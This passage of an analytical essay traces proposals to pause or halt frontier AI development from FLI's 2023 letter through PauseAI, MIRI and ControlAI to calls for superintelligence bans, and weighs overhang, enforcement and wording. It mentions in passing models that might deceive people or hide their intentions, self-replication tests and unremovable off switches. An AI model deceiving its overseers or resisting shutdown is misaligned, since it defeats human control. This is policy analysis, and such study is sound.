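The overhang is thus a weak objection to the six-month pause but a serious one to a halt of many years. Alexander raised it against a short pause, where it applies least. Anyone who took it seriously in 2023 had a reason to want a short pause or none at all, but no reason to remove the time limit. Supporters of an open-ended halt can reply that they would lift it only once people know how to control stronger systems, when a jump would do less harm.

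Belrose's other main argument was that safety research needs strong models to experiment on. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and she thought their theories had mostly led nowhere. Daniel Filan, another participant, replied that some of the early theory had held up. The few alignment researchers Alexander had asked said they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. If they were typical, six months without a stronger model would have done little harm to alignment research.

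### A pause that starts when tests find danger

Supporters of the surgical pause think the timing matters more than the length. They want the leading lab to wait until it is about to build dangerous AI, when safety researchers have the best models to study, and then stop for almost as long as its lead allows. Alexander suggested that a lab with a two-year lead should pause for 1.9999 years. A lab may not know how close it is to dangerous AI or how far ahead of its rivals it is. He reported that supporters would therefore err well on the side of caution about both.

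Amodei now criticises the 2023 letter on similar grounds. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that he wrote in September 2026 that the letter had been premature, because the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents or deceive people, and that studying alignment on them was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. That is a good argument for pausing later, but if labs have a smaller lead by then, they will have less time for a pause.

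Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, contributed to the 2023 debate under a pseudonym that identified him only as a researcher at a major AI lab. He wanted regulation to require developers to stop improving a system once standard tests showed that it had reached a set level of risk, and to resume only when they had enough evidence that the harm would not occur. One test could measure whether a model can copy itself and survive without human help. The developer would have to pause if, for example, the model could complete 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability.

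Shah thought this better than an immediate limit at GPT-4 for several reasons. Researchers would have stronger models to work with when the pause came. Clear evidence of danger would make people more willing to pause, and probably for longer. Society would meanwhile gain experience with AI. A later pause would also be easier to agree on, because most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and no company would have to give up anything it was already doing.

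Shah conceded that an unconditional pause is easier to explain to the public and harder for companies to game. A tested threshold could also fail to catch a dangerous model, though he thought regulators could make that risk very small by setting the threshold low. A supporter of an immediate ban on very large models replied that nobody could write a clear criterion for "too dangerous", so governments should ban everything above some size until a regulator existed to judge. Shah answered that "more powerful than GPT-4" was already such a criterion. He was right, but developers can apply a size limit before training, even though it is cruder. Shah wanted to evaluate models after training, and some may be dangerous by then.

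Companies had begun to make promises of this kind. Alexander mentioned OpenAI and, earlier, DeepMind, but found some promises more believable than others. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same month as the debate. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

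That commitment lasted less than two and a half years. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic issued a new version of the policy without it, PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in June two senior Anthropic staff called instead for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow frontier development.

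The end of a voluntary promise supports one objection Shah took seriously, that a company which pauses alone loses ground to less cautious rivals. It does not show that his plan would fail, because he had asked for regulation. A rule that binds every competitor would remove much of the competitive pressure, but only in the countries that adopt it.

According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It said it might extend the delay in January if it was not satisfied. No incident had prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

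The terms of Anthropic's delay resemble FLI's more than Shah's. Anthropic's "at least six weeks" and FLI's "at least 6 months" are both minimums, and Anthropic started its delay on its own judgement, without a published test. Unlike FLI, however, Anthropic said when it would review the delay and what it would consider.

Amodei also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reported that Anthropic would try this itself, with a wait of only 14 days. Each wait would have a fixed length but would start when a stronger model arrived, so a fixed term can evidently be combined with a trigger based on capability.

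### Temporary pauses that become permanent

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, had the opposite worry, that a pause might never end. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, but thought an indefinite one would be substantially worse. The computer scientist Henry Kautz had already warned in the comments on Aaronson's blog that a government moratorium would not stop at six months.

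Barnett divided past moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. The first group included the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, the FDA's partial moratorium on genetic screening in 2013, and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research. The second included above-ground nuclear tests, which the nuclear powers suspended in 1958 and signed a treaty against in 1963, and human cloning and changes to the human germline, which many countries have outlawed. FLI's letter had cited gain-of-function research, cloning and germline editing together as technologies that society had paused, although gain-of-function research belongs in the first group and the other two in the second.

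Six or so examples are too few to establish how often a pause becomes permanent, and the nuclear moratorium collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, before the treaty replaced it. Still, whether a pause lasts may depend on whether people object to the result itself. Scientists wanted to continue the DNA and gain-of-function work, and those moratoria gave way to rules that allowed it. With cloning, many people object to the result even if the procedure is safe. AI could follow either course, because it is very profitable and many people dislike the idea of machines that outdo them.

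In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would impose restrictions with no predictable end date that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. They might write an indefinite ban into law, regulate so strictly that the effect was the same, or keep extending a temporary pause. His example was Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident and later abandoned nuclear power altogether.

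He thought an AI pause would tend to get longer. Nobody can prove that an AI system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions, so a government that waited for proof could wait for decades. The overhang would grow every year, making the pause more frightening to lift, and the government could find that it had waited too long to end the pause safely.

Such a pause would also become harder to enforce. Barnett used an estimate of the human brain's computing power to suggest that 10^24 FLOP might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. MIRI later set its cap at that level. That much computing cost only about $1 million in 2023, and the price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban on chip technology made computing eleven times as expensive, the price could return to its old level in about a decade. Better algorithms, which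 small teams can find, would reduce the cost further. Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state. He preferred licences for powerful systems and compulsory liability insurance.

Shah replied that governments could also ban hardware development and AI research, which would be much easier than creating a police state. These bans would certainly slow the fall in prices, but Barnett had already argued that stopping research would mean policing what most countries treat as free speech. Other readers thought governments would give up the pause before they accepted such surveillance. In that case, a long pause would more likely end in disorder, with the overhang at its largest. According to Alexander, Manheim agreed with Barnett that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but did not believe a policy would stay in force indefinitely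 once everyone agreed it was irrelevant.

Manheim's reply depends on everyone agreeing, and people who want to stop AI for the sake of jobs or human dignity might never agree. When a fixed-term law expires, the people who want to continue it have to win a new vote, whereas under an open-ended law, the people who want to end it have to convince the decision-maker that the condition holds. Germany showed that a government can still extend a law that has an end date, but it has to make the decision again.

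## What advocates asked for when the six months ran out

By 22 September 2023, six months after the date on FLI's letter, no lab had paused. FLI treated that day as the letter's expiry, although it had asked labs to stop for at least six months and that period had never begun. FLI then made a different request instead of repeating the original one.

The industry had grown in the meantime. In July, Meta released Llama 2 and Anthropic released Claude 2, Hurst (2023) noted in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*. OpenAI had just introduced the image generator DALL-E 3, and Google planned to release its Gemini model that autumn, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed* (2023). On 25 September, Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on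 AI* (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun.

FLI's terms would have allowed most of this. Llama 2 and Claude 2 were not more powerful than GPT-4, and the letter did not restrict investment. Gemini is the most likely breach, because Google was presumably training it during those months.

### The September press release

In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), published on 21 September, FLI asked governments to require rigorous audits of powerful AI systems and the registration of large accumulations of computing power. It also wanted developers to need a licence to deploy such systems, which they would get only by proving them "safe, secure, and ethical".

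FLI was summarising its policy paper from April, but the summary was stricter. In April, FLI had wanted auditors to certify a system if its developer had taken appropriate measures and disclosed any remaining risks that it considered tolerable. The summary called for proof that a system is safe, which is harder to provide. The difference may only be due to the bluntness of a press release.

In one respect FLI was asking for less than in March, because these licences covered deployment rather than training, the subject of the letter. A lab could have trained a model far beyond GPT-4 and needed permission only to put it into use, which is a serious gap if a model can be dangerous before its release. FLI had not given up on controlling training, since *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), dated 10 September, also calls for licences for large training runs. Apart from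 recalling the March letter, that document mentions six months only as the interval at which governments should meet again.

FLI published statements from eight signatories with the press release, and none of them asked for another pause. The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that there had been "lots of photo opportunities" but no new laws. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, wanted leaders to be able to "steer and halt development when it becomes dangerous". He also told Axios that the British summit was the best hope for "slowing down" AI. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* called this a subtle reframing of his original goal.

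### A test in place of a date

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, still wanted a pause. He told The Guardian that work on models more powerful than the existing ones had to stop "until they can meet agreed-upon safety standards", and that agreeing on the standards would "naturally cause the pause" (quoted in The Decoder). In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he compared AI with medicines. A company cannot sell a new drug in America until it has convinced experts at the Food and Drug Administration that the benefits outweigh the risks, however long that takes.

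Tegmark wanted to replace the date with a test. A lab would wait until it passed, which could take a week or ten years, or never happen, so nobody had to choose a length in advance. Labs could also shorten their wait by doing safety work, which they could not do with a fixed date, and Tegmark expected companies to spend more on safety as a result.

Standards cause a pause only if they are hard to meet and the developer has to prove that it meets them. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, described a different arrangement in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?*. Developers would run specific tests and pause only if a model failed. Schuett said the length of such a pause would not be arbitrary, and he thought there might be many pauses rather than the one FLI had wanted. If nobody knew how to test for some danger, a lab would continue under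 Schuett's plan but remain paused under Tegmark's.

Albergotti objected to the FDA comparison on the grounds that regulators test a drug after it has been made, which may be too late for AI. Tegmark answered that governments also control dangerous biological research while it is happening. When Albergotti replied that a lab had leaked anyway, Tegmark said this was a reason for even stronger rules.

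On 30 October 2023, two days before the British summit, FLI published its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy*, which added a check before training. It adapted the four safety levels in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy but called for governments to enforce them. A system would enter a level by reaching either the compute or the capability threshold for that level.

| Level | Compute | Capability | Needed before training | Needed before deployment |
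|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No figure | No meaningful risk of catastrophe | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | No figure | Early signs of dangerous abilities | Registration with a national authority | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 3 | 10^26 FLOP | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or some autonomy | National approval of a safety plan | National approval of evidence that the risk of major harm is below a set figure |
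| 4 | 10^27 FLOP | Could make AGI possible | International approval of a safety plan | International certification of a formal proof of safety |

Until these rules were in force, FLI wanted an "immediate pause" on every system that did not meet the standards. Most of the authorities that would judge compliance did not exist, so at the upper levels the pause would have lasted at least until governments created them. At level 4, FLI proposed that the UN Security Council grant approval until an international agency existed. That would have given each of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, a veto over AGI.

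At level 4, the developer would have to prove mathematically that its model was controllable, aligned with human values and resistant to malicious use, and that nobody could remove its off switch. In 2023 nobody knew how to write "aligned with human values" as a mathematical specification, let alone prove that a large model satisfied it. FLI reported in its newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had just published a paper arguing that such proofs were the only way to guarantee that AGI would be safe. Tegmark and Omohundro admitted technical obstacles.

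So FLI was already proposing something close to a prohibition on AGI, with a condition for lifting it, two years before it asked for a prohibition on superintelligence. It also said who would decide whether to lift it, which it did not do in 2025. For models trained with somewhat more compute than GPT-4, however, the October policy was looser than the March letter. If GPT-4 took about 10^25 FLOP, the figure PauseAI used, a lab could have trained a model with several times as much compute after only registering it, unless the model's capabilities put it in level 3.

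FLI ended the document with "So let's not pause AI", but it still wanted developers to pause training ever-larger models until they met reasonable safety standards. FLI probably wanted to reassure readers who liked the AI they already had. It distinguished "commercial AI", such as medical diagnostics and self-driving cars, from the pursuit of AGI and ultimately superintelligence, and argued that most of the benefits people wanted came from commercial AI.

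### Whether FLI had expected a pause

Tegmark told Albergotti that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He said his key goal had been to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, because people who were anxious about it feared being called Luddites. He considered the letter a success by that measure and pointed to the hearings in the US Senate. But he said this after the labs had ignored the request for a pause, so he had an obvious reason to describe his aim as something he had achieved.

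Remarks made before the deadline give his account some support. Elon Musk said in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had signed to put his view on record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had guessed in March that the organisers meant the letter as a "conversation starter". These remarks suggest that people on both sides thought a pause unlikely, but they are weaker evidence of what FLI itself was trying to do.

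In its FAQs of 31 March 2023, FLI wrote that its "central hope" was that the companies in the AI race would pause and work out together how to proceed more safely. It also wrote that the letter could help build political will, which is closer to what Tegmark said in September. By 12 April, FLI was offering governments its recommendations "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call", so it was at least prepared for a refusal.

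Tegmark's claim that he did not expect the demand to be met is believable, since campaigners often ask for things they do not expect to get. His claim that the key goal was to legitimise the debate is harder to accept as an account of FLI's aims, because FLI had publicly named a different goal at the time. Legitimising the debate may have been Tegmark's own priority, and FLI may have kept quiet about it because a demand is easier to ignore when the organisation making it admits that it does not expect to succeed.

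Aguirre later wrote that nobody should lift the pause until developers had shown outside bodies that scaling was safe, and that this was "what the FLI pause letter asks for". His reading fits the letter's general rule that developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident in them, but FLI had not made such a demonstration a condition for ending the six-month pause.

How much the missed deadline can explain depends on what FLI originally wanted. If FLI never expected the labs to stop, it learned little from their refusal. If it sincerely hoped they would, the refusal was a good reason to stop asking companies and turn to governments. But it was a weak reason to drop the end date, since governments can also pass laws that expire.

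### The retrospective of March 2024

On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. He concluded that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside" and that lawmakers must now act. He wanted shared safety protocols with independent audits, regulators with real powers, legal liability for harm, public funding for safety research and stronger cybersecurity. He did not renew the request for a pause or mention the four levels and the mathematical proofs from October, so his demands were milder than FLI's five months earlier.

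Aguirre also criticised companies for planning to keep experimenting until their models were manifestly dangerous "and only then considering a pause". He compared this to braking when a car's front wheels are already over a cliff. The criticism applies to any pause that starts when a test finds danger, including the one Rohin Shah had defended in the 2023 debate. Shah, however, thought regulators could set the threshold low enough to leave a safety margin.

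A less prominent passage is closer to what FLI would ask for in 2025. Aguirre saw no reason to believe that people needed "vastly more complex, powerful, opaque, and uncontrollable systems" to get the benefits of AI. He preferred systems that people could control and use on specific problems. In 2023 FLI had mostly argued that labs were moving too fast, but someone who accepts Aguirre's argument may not want them to build the most powerful systems at any speed.

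He did see progress in regulation. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed a declaration at the British summit, and the European Parliament had passed the EU AI Act. In its newsletter *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024), FLI said that far more had happened than it could have predicted.

It is difficult to tell how much of this the letter caused. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, told Hurst that FLI had been arguing about the EU Act since the European Commission first proposed it, when GPT-3 was the model under discussion. ChatGPT was also released four months before the letter, and governments would probably have paid more attention to AI in 2023 even without FLI. But the letter had some effect on what politicians discussed, since it was cited at the Senate hearing and the European Parliament sent a formal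 reply.

### Whether the letter harmed the cause

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, declined to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it deeply flawed, but at the time he was glad it existed. Commenting on FLI's superintelligence statement in 2025, he wrote that he had been wrong to be glad. He thought the letter had weakened the impact of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction and had given opponents "a club with which to browbeat or mock" anyone who said future AI might be dangerous. They could claim that any such person must have wanted a pause in 2023 or want one now, which he said was usually untrue.

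The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had said something similar by the time the six months ran out. He told Axios that the organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with AI developers, whose help they would need. "It hurts the cause," he said. Hoffman had an interest in the outcome because he had co-founded an AI company, Inflection. Mowshowitz had no such stake and was correcting his own earlier judgement, so he is more persuasive. But he was giving his impression of several years of argument, and nobody can know how those arguments would have gone without the letter.

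His claim about the extinction warning is partly doubtful, because the heads of three leading labs signed the warning two months after FLI's letter, so the letter had not deterred them. The harm may have come afterwards, if people read the warning as another call for a pause. FLI made that reading easier by endorsing the warning and demanding a pause on the same day. The Center for AI Safety does not seem to resent the letter. In 2025 it described the superintelligence statement as building on both its own warning and FLI's call for a pause.

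The organisers and several signatories thought the letter had helped. Tegmark said he was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter" in starting a discussion. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and FLI, found the public's response "mindblowing", and Stuart Russell thought governments had finally begun to take the warning seriously. They had an interest in thinking well of a letter they had written or signed, and they were judging it after only six months. Mowshowitz was looking at how opponents had used it since. Both views could be right if the letter got people talking about the danger in 2023 and later made those who did easier to caricature.

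Mowshowitz's complaint about the call for a pause would apply just as well to a pause with no end date. He returned to the question of wording in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), about a letter from staff at leading AI labs. He thought the letter had won support partly because it spoke of "pacing" development and avoided older terms such as pause, slowdown and shutdown. The letter also asked for preparations to intervene later, so people could sign it without believing that the time to stop had come.

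## Open-ended halts and bans proposed between 2023 and mid-2025

By the time FLI called for a prohibition with no end date in October 2025, other campaigners had been making open-ended demands for two and a half years. Yudkowsky's essay in TIME came out in the same week as the six-month letter. He feared AI smarter than humans but wanted to stop all large training runs, because a lab might cross a critical threshold without noticing. He considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters at all.

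Many early campaigners proposed restricting a much wider class of systems than the one they feared. By 2025, more of them were calling for a ban on superintelligence itself.

### PauseAI and the word "pause"

PauseAI protested at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. In its announcement, PauseAI (2023) called for an "immediate and indefinite pause on frontier AI research and development". In its press release for the protest, the group urged the summit to ban the creation of superintelligent AI. PauseAI evidently saw these demands as compatible. It wanted rules that applied before training began, since a new capability is hard to contain once it exists. If governments enforce a ban on superintelligence at that stage, it comes close to a halt on frontier training.

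In the 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI called for a treaty signed by every UN member state. An international agency would have to approve any training run for a model above roughly a billion parameters, and developers would have to guarantee safety above roughly a trillion. Inspectors would look for secret runs by tracking GPUs, monitoring energy use and visiting data centres. This monitoring works only while large training runs are expensive and a few companies make the chips. PauseAI thought training a superintelligence might one day cost a few thousand dollars, so it suggested limits on better chips and on publishing better algorithms. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* also suggests pausing hardware improvements to address compute overhang.

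In February 2025 PauseAI changed the headline of its proposal from "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" to "the most powerful general AI systems". It now called the pause "temporary", although the pause would still last until people knew how to build such systems safely. Instead of comparing systems with GPT-4's capabilities, the proposal now used a score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so the limit hardly moved, and PauseAI mainly removed the name of a model that was almost two years old.

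Holly Elmore, who had come to AI from animal advocacy, defended "pause" as a slogan in the September 2023 debate. She meant a "global, indefinite moratorium" on developing frontier models until it was safe to proceed. She argued that a public message must be short and clear. To understand "Align AI", people must grasp a technical problem that is easy to get wrong, and "Regulate AI" could mean many conflicting things. She thought "Pause AI" was simple and hard to misread in a harmful way. It could also appeal to people worried about jobs or disinformation, since a halt would keep those harms from getting worse. Campaigners would not need to draft a law, only to show what they wanted and that many people agreed.

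Elmore mainly wanted to shift the burden of proof, so that companies would have to show that AI is safe before they could resume building it, instead of critics having to show that it is dangerous. This is a good argument for an open-ended halt, but it does little to justify the word "pause". FLI's six-month pause would not have shifted the burden for long, because labs could have resumed afterwards whether or not they had shown that AI was safe. Many people also take a pause to be short, so the word makes an indefinite moratorium sound milder than it is. This may win supporters, but it can also make campaigners look evasive.

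She gave three reasons not to wait until AI was almost dangerous: nobody knows where that point is, a breach so close to it could be disastrous, and winning support takes an unpredictable amount of time. She conceded that better algorithms could create an overhang large enough to make a pause too dangerous, though she did not expect it. Her remedy was to raise the compute limit on a schedule. She also worried that the slogan could become partisan. She thought that if Donald Trump said he wanted to pause AI, his opponents would turn against the idea overnight.

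### Colbourn's "stop"

Shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, Greg Colbourn, another effective altruist, called for a global stop to frontier AI development. He explained that his draft had said "indefinite global pause", but after reading Scott Alexander's classification of positions on pausing, he thought "stop", with a restart when it was safe, was cleaner.

Colbourn's own account is direct evidence that commentary changed a campaigner's wording. But Alexander had classified the positions without attacking Colbourn's, and Colbourn already wanted an indefinite halt. He changed only the label for his demand, and not everywhere, since one of his headings still says that the pause must be indefinite. His account cannot show that commentary had the same effect at FLI.

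Colbourn's conditions for lifting the stop are closer to FLI's 2025 text, which required both scientific consensus and public buy-in. Under his proposal, governments could let AI development resume if almost all experts agreed that it was safe, or if the world's people gave a democratic mandate to go ahead despite some risk. Ideally he wanted both, with a global referendum, but he would have accepted either. He also wanted the original agreement to set out how to decide when experts had reached a consensus, which FLI did not specify.

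For enforcement, Colbourn proposed controls on chips and hardware research, but he put more weight on taboo. He argued that preventing human reproductive cloning doesn't require a global police state because almost everyone finds cloning abhorrent. The comparison is only partly convincing, since few people stand to make a fortune from cloning humans, whereas companies were already investing billions of dollars in AI.

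Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that he also favoured a pause, but wanted governments to tie it to tests of each model's risks. He was not sure what a pause would mean without such a test for resuming, and he thought governments were more likely to agree to clear criteria. He also believed that training compute could grow at least a hundredfold before AI threatened the world. Colbourn answered that this growth would take only a couple of years, so there was no reason to run the risk.

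### MIRI asks governments to shut it down

MIRI began in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research, because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the technical problem in time.

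MIRI wanted major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people's understanding of such systems had "drastically changed" and they could keep the systems away from malicious or careless users. MIRI admitted that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to continue. Its president, Nate Soares, therefore suggested enhancing human intelligence or emulating human brains on computers instead of building AGI. He expected the risks to be lower and success easier to recognise, but these technologies may be decades away.

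In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI hoped for agreements that would keep frontier AI on hold "for a very long time", so that people could work out a realistic way to proceed. In May, it published a communications strategy with the objective "Shut it Down", where "it" meant the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. A footnote added that never building smarter-than-human AI would be tragic, and that people should build it once they knew how to do so safely. By December, MIRI (2024) was saying that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research.

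Elmore looked for a phrase that many people could accept, but MIRI preferred to say exactly what it believed because it thought compromise would produce laws too weak to matter. It said other organisations agreed with it in private but published a weaker version. MIRI did make a smaller request of unconvinced governments, asking them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development quickly if they later chose to.

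Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought the institute's advantage lay in technical research and did not expect substantial regulatory success within one to three years.

### Naming superintelligence as the target

Other campaigners had meanwhile begun to call for bans on AGI and superintelligence by name. In November 2023 Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) that states prohibit both outright, along with any system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. States would regulate systems trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. The ban would apply to armed forces as well as companies, and to possessing and using the prohibited systems as well as training them. PauseAI's figure for GPT-4's training compute was above the 10^24 limit, so governments would have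 had to switch that model off.

Countries would report their large collections of chips, admit outside evaluators and rehearse stopping a training run in progress. An international agency would lower the compute limit as algorithms improved and research how to control powerful AI. It could lift the limit once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely. The agency would therefore be judging its own research, which is awkward for such an important decision.

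Miotti also founded ControlAI, which published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, he named superintelligence as the one key threat the plan dealt with. ControlAI wanted countries to immediately adopt laws and institutions that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for the next 20 years. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states from causing the national rules to collapse. In the last phase, researchers would work out how to measure intelligence and engineer AI that people could control.

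ControlAI used the figure of 20 years to describe how strong the rules should be. It wrote that its plan should solve the problem for "at least 20 years" and did not propose that the rules expire after that. FLI's "at least 6 months" was also a minimum. The rules had to last long enough for the scientific work, but ControlAI did not show why that work should take 20 years.

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* turned this into requests to individual governments, starting with a ban on the "deliberate" development of superintelligence. Such a ban would not cover a lab that developed superintelligence by accident, and any lab could claim that it was only building a better assistant. ControlAI therefore also wanted to prohibit dangerous capabilities, which would apply regardless of a lab's intentions.

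Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, had been arguing against superhuman AI since 2023. He first posted *Close the Gates* (Aguirre 2023) in November of that year, a few weeks after FLI had called for an immediate pause on systems that did not meet its safety standards. The essay's subtitle refers to "choosing not to develop superhuman general-purpose artificial intelligence" and gives no condition under which development could go ahead. Aguirre had therefore published the main idea of the 2025 statement almost two years before the statement appeared.

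In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre distinguished AI tools, which people direct, from systems that combine high intelligence with generality and autonomy. He wanted people to have the tools but not build the autonomous general systems. This distinction explains why someone might ban one kind of AI instead of slowing all AI development. But it is hard to enforce, because a developer can turn a general model into an agent by letting it plan and act for itself.

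Aguirre proposed global limits on the compute used both to train models and to run them. The limit on running them addresses Nora Belrose's objection that existing models would keep improving under a limit on training alone. Chips could enforce this limit by stopping a model once it had used the amount of computation licensed by an authority, until the authority granted more. Hardware could also cap a model's speed or produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute used to train it. Governments would have to get such chips adopted worldwide, and older chips would leave a gap in enforcement for years.

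MIRI's leaders also gave superintelligence more prominence. An August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, described a treaty to pause AI development before it reached superintelligence. On 16 September, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction.

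The draft treaty that accompanies the book, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test a model against that definition, the draft limits training to 10^24 FLOP and presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A lab could not defend itself by denying that intent, as it might under a ban on deliberate development. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence.

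The treaty has no end date, but the safeguards against loosening it are surprisingly weak. An Executive Council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, can change the compute limit by a simple majority of those voting. At least ten members must be present, and none has a veto. If the treaty's secretariat proposed a higher limit, six votes could be enough to approve it, and the council would not have to find that superintelligence had become safe. An exemption for a particular use, such as medical technology, needs two-thirds. The text is only meant as an illustration, but under its rules six governments facing commercial pressure could undo much of the ban.

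Miotti's 2023 proposal and the book's treaty both set the limit at 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, training with 10^24 FLOP in September 2025 was equivalent to training with about seven and a half times as much compute in November 2023. The newer limit is looser in that sense, but it is still far below what leading labs use, so it would halt frontier training just as MIRI had demanded in 2024. MIRI therefore named a narrower target in the title but hardly narrowed the rules it proposed.

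Six days after the book came out, on 22 September 2025, more than 200 politicians and scientists, ten of them Nobel laureates, issued a call for AI red lines. The Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly. The signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it, and to enforce the agreement. They suggested some possible red lines, such as mass surveillance, AI that copies itself without human control, or the use of AI to design biological weapons, but did not specify what the red lines should be.

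This call set a date for the prohibitions to start but no end date. Leaving the list of prohibitions open probably made the call easier to sign, since someone who cared only about surveillance did not have to endorse a ban on superintelligence. It also left governments free to agree on a few easy cases and treat the work as finished.

### Company goals and shorter forecasts

Superintelligence became the campaigns' target possibly because AI companies began to say openly that they were trying to build it, and because forecasters began to expect advanced AI much sooner.

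In the spring of 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Newsletter* described AGI as the stated goal of many commercial labs. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control superintelligence, which it thought could arrive within the decade. The team's purpose was safety, but its creation showed that the company took the prospect seriously. Companies mostly began to call superintelligence their goal in 2024 and 2025.

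By then, forecasters already expected AGI sooner than they once had. PauseAI reported in November 2023 that the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date for the first AGI from 2047 to 2026 in 18 months. Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll that autumn, and their median estimate was nine years until AGI. The table lists these dates beside the demands that explicitly targeted AI beyond human level.

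| Date | Demands | Company goals | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | | OpenAI forms a team to control superintelligence | OpenAI says it could arrive this decade |
| Autumn 2023 | PauseAI's press release, Miotti's treaty, Aguirre's first essay | | Metaculus gives 2026 for AGI; MIRI staff expect it in about nine years |
| 2024 | *A Narrow Path* | OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, founds Safe Superintelligence | |
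| Early 2025 | Keep the Future Human | Sam Altman writes that OpenAI is starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence | *AI 2027* describes superintelligence arriving within a few years |
| Mid-2025 | | Meta creates Meta Superintelligence Labs | |
| September 2025 | The book by Yudkowsky and Soares | | |

The companies' change of language came too late to explain the first of these demands. Miotti cited the companies' aims in 2023, but he treated AGI and superintelligence as nearly the same project and proposed banning both. The later announcements may have helped the narrower target of superintelligence alone to spread, because a ban is easier to explain when companies advertise the thing to be banned than when only its critics talk about it. That could matter for FLI's statement, which came less than four months after Meta's announcement.

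Forecasts fit the timing better. MIRI said GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made a dangerous AGI seem possible with few further advances. By Colbourn's rough calculation, the effective compute behind the best models was growing about 10.5-fold a year, because training compute was growing 4.2-fold and algorithms were improving 2.5-fold. Starting from 10^25 FLOP in 2022, that rate gives roughly 10^28 in 2025 and 10^31 in 2028, a range in which he thought AGI was likely.

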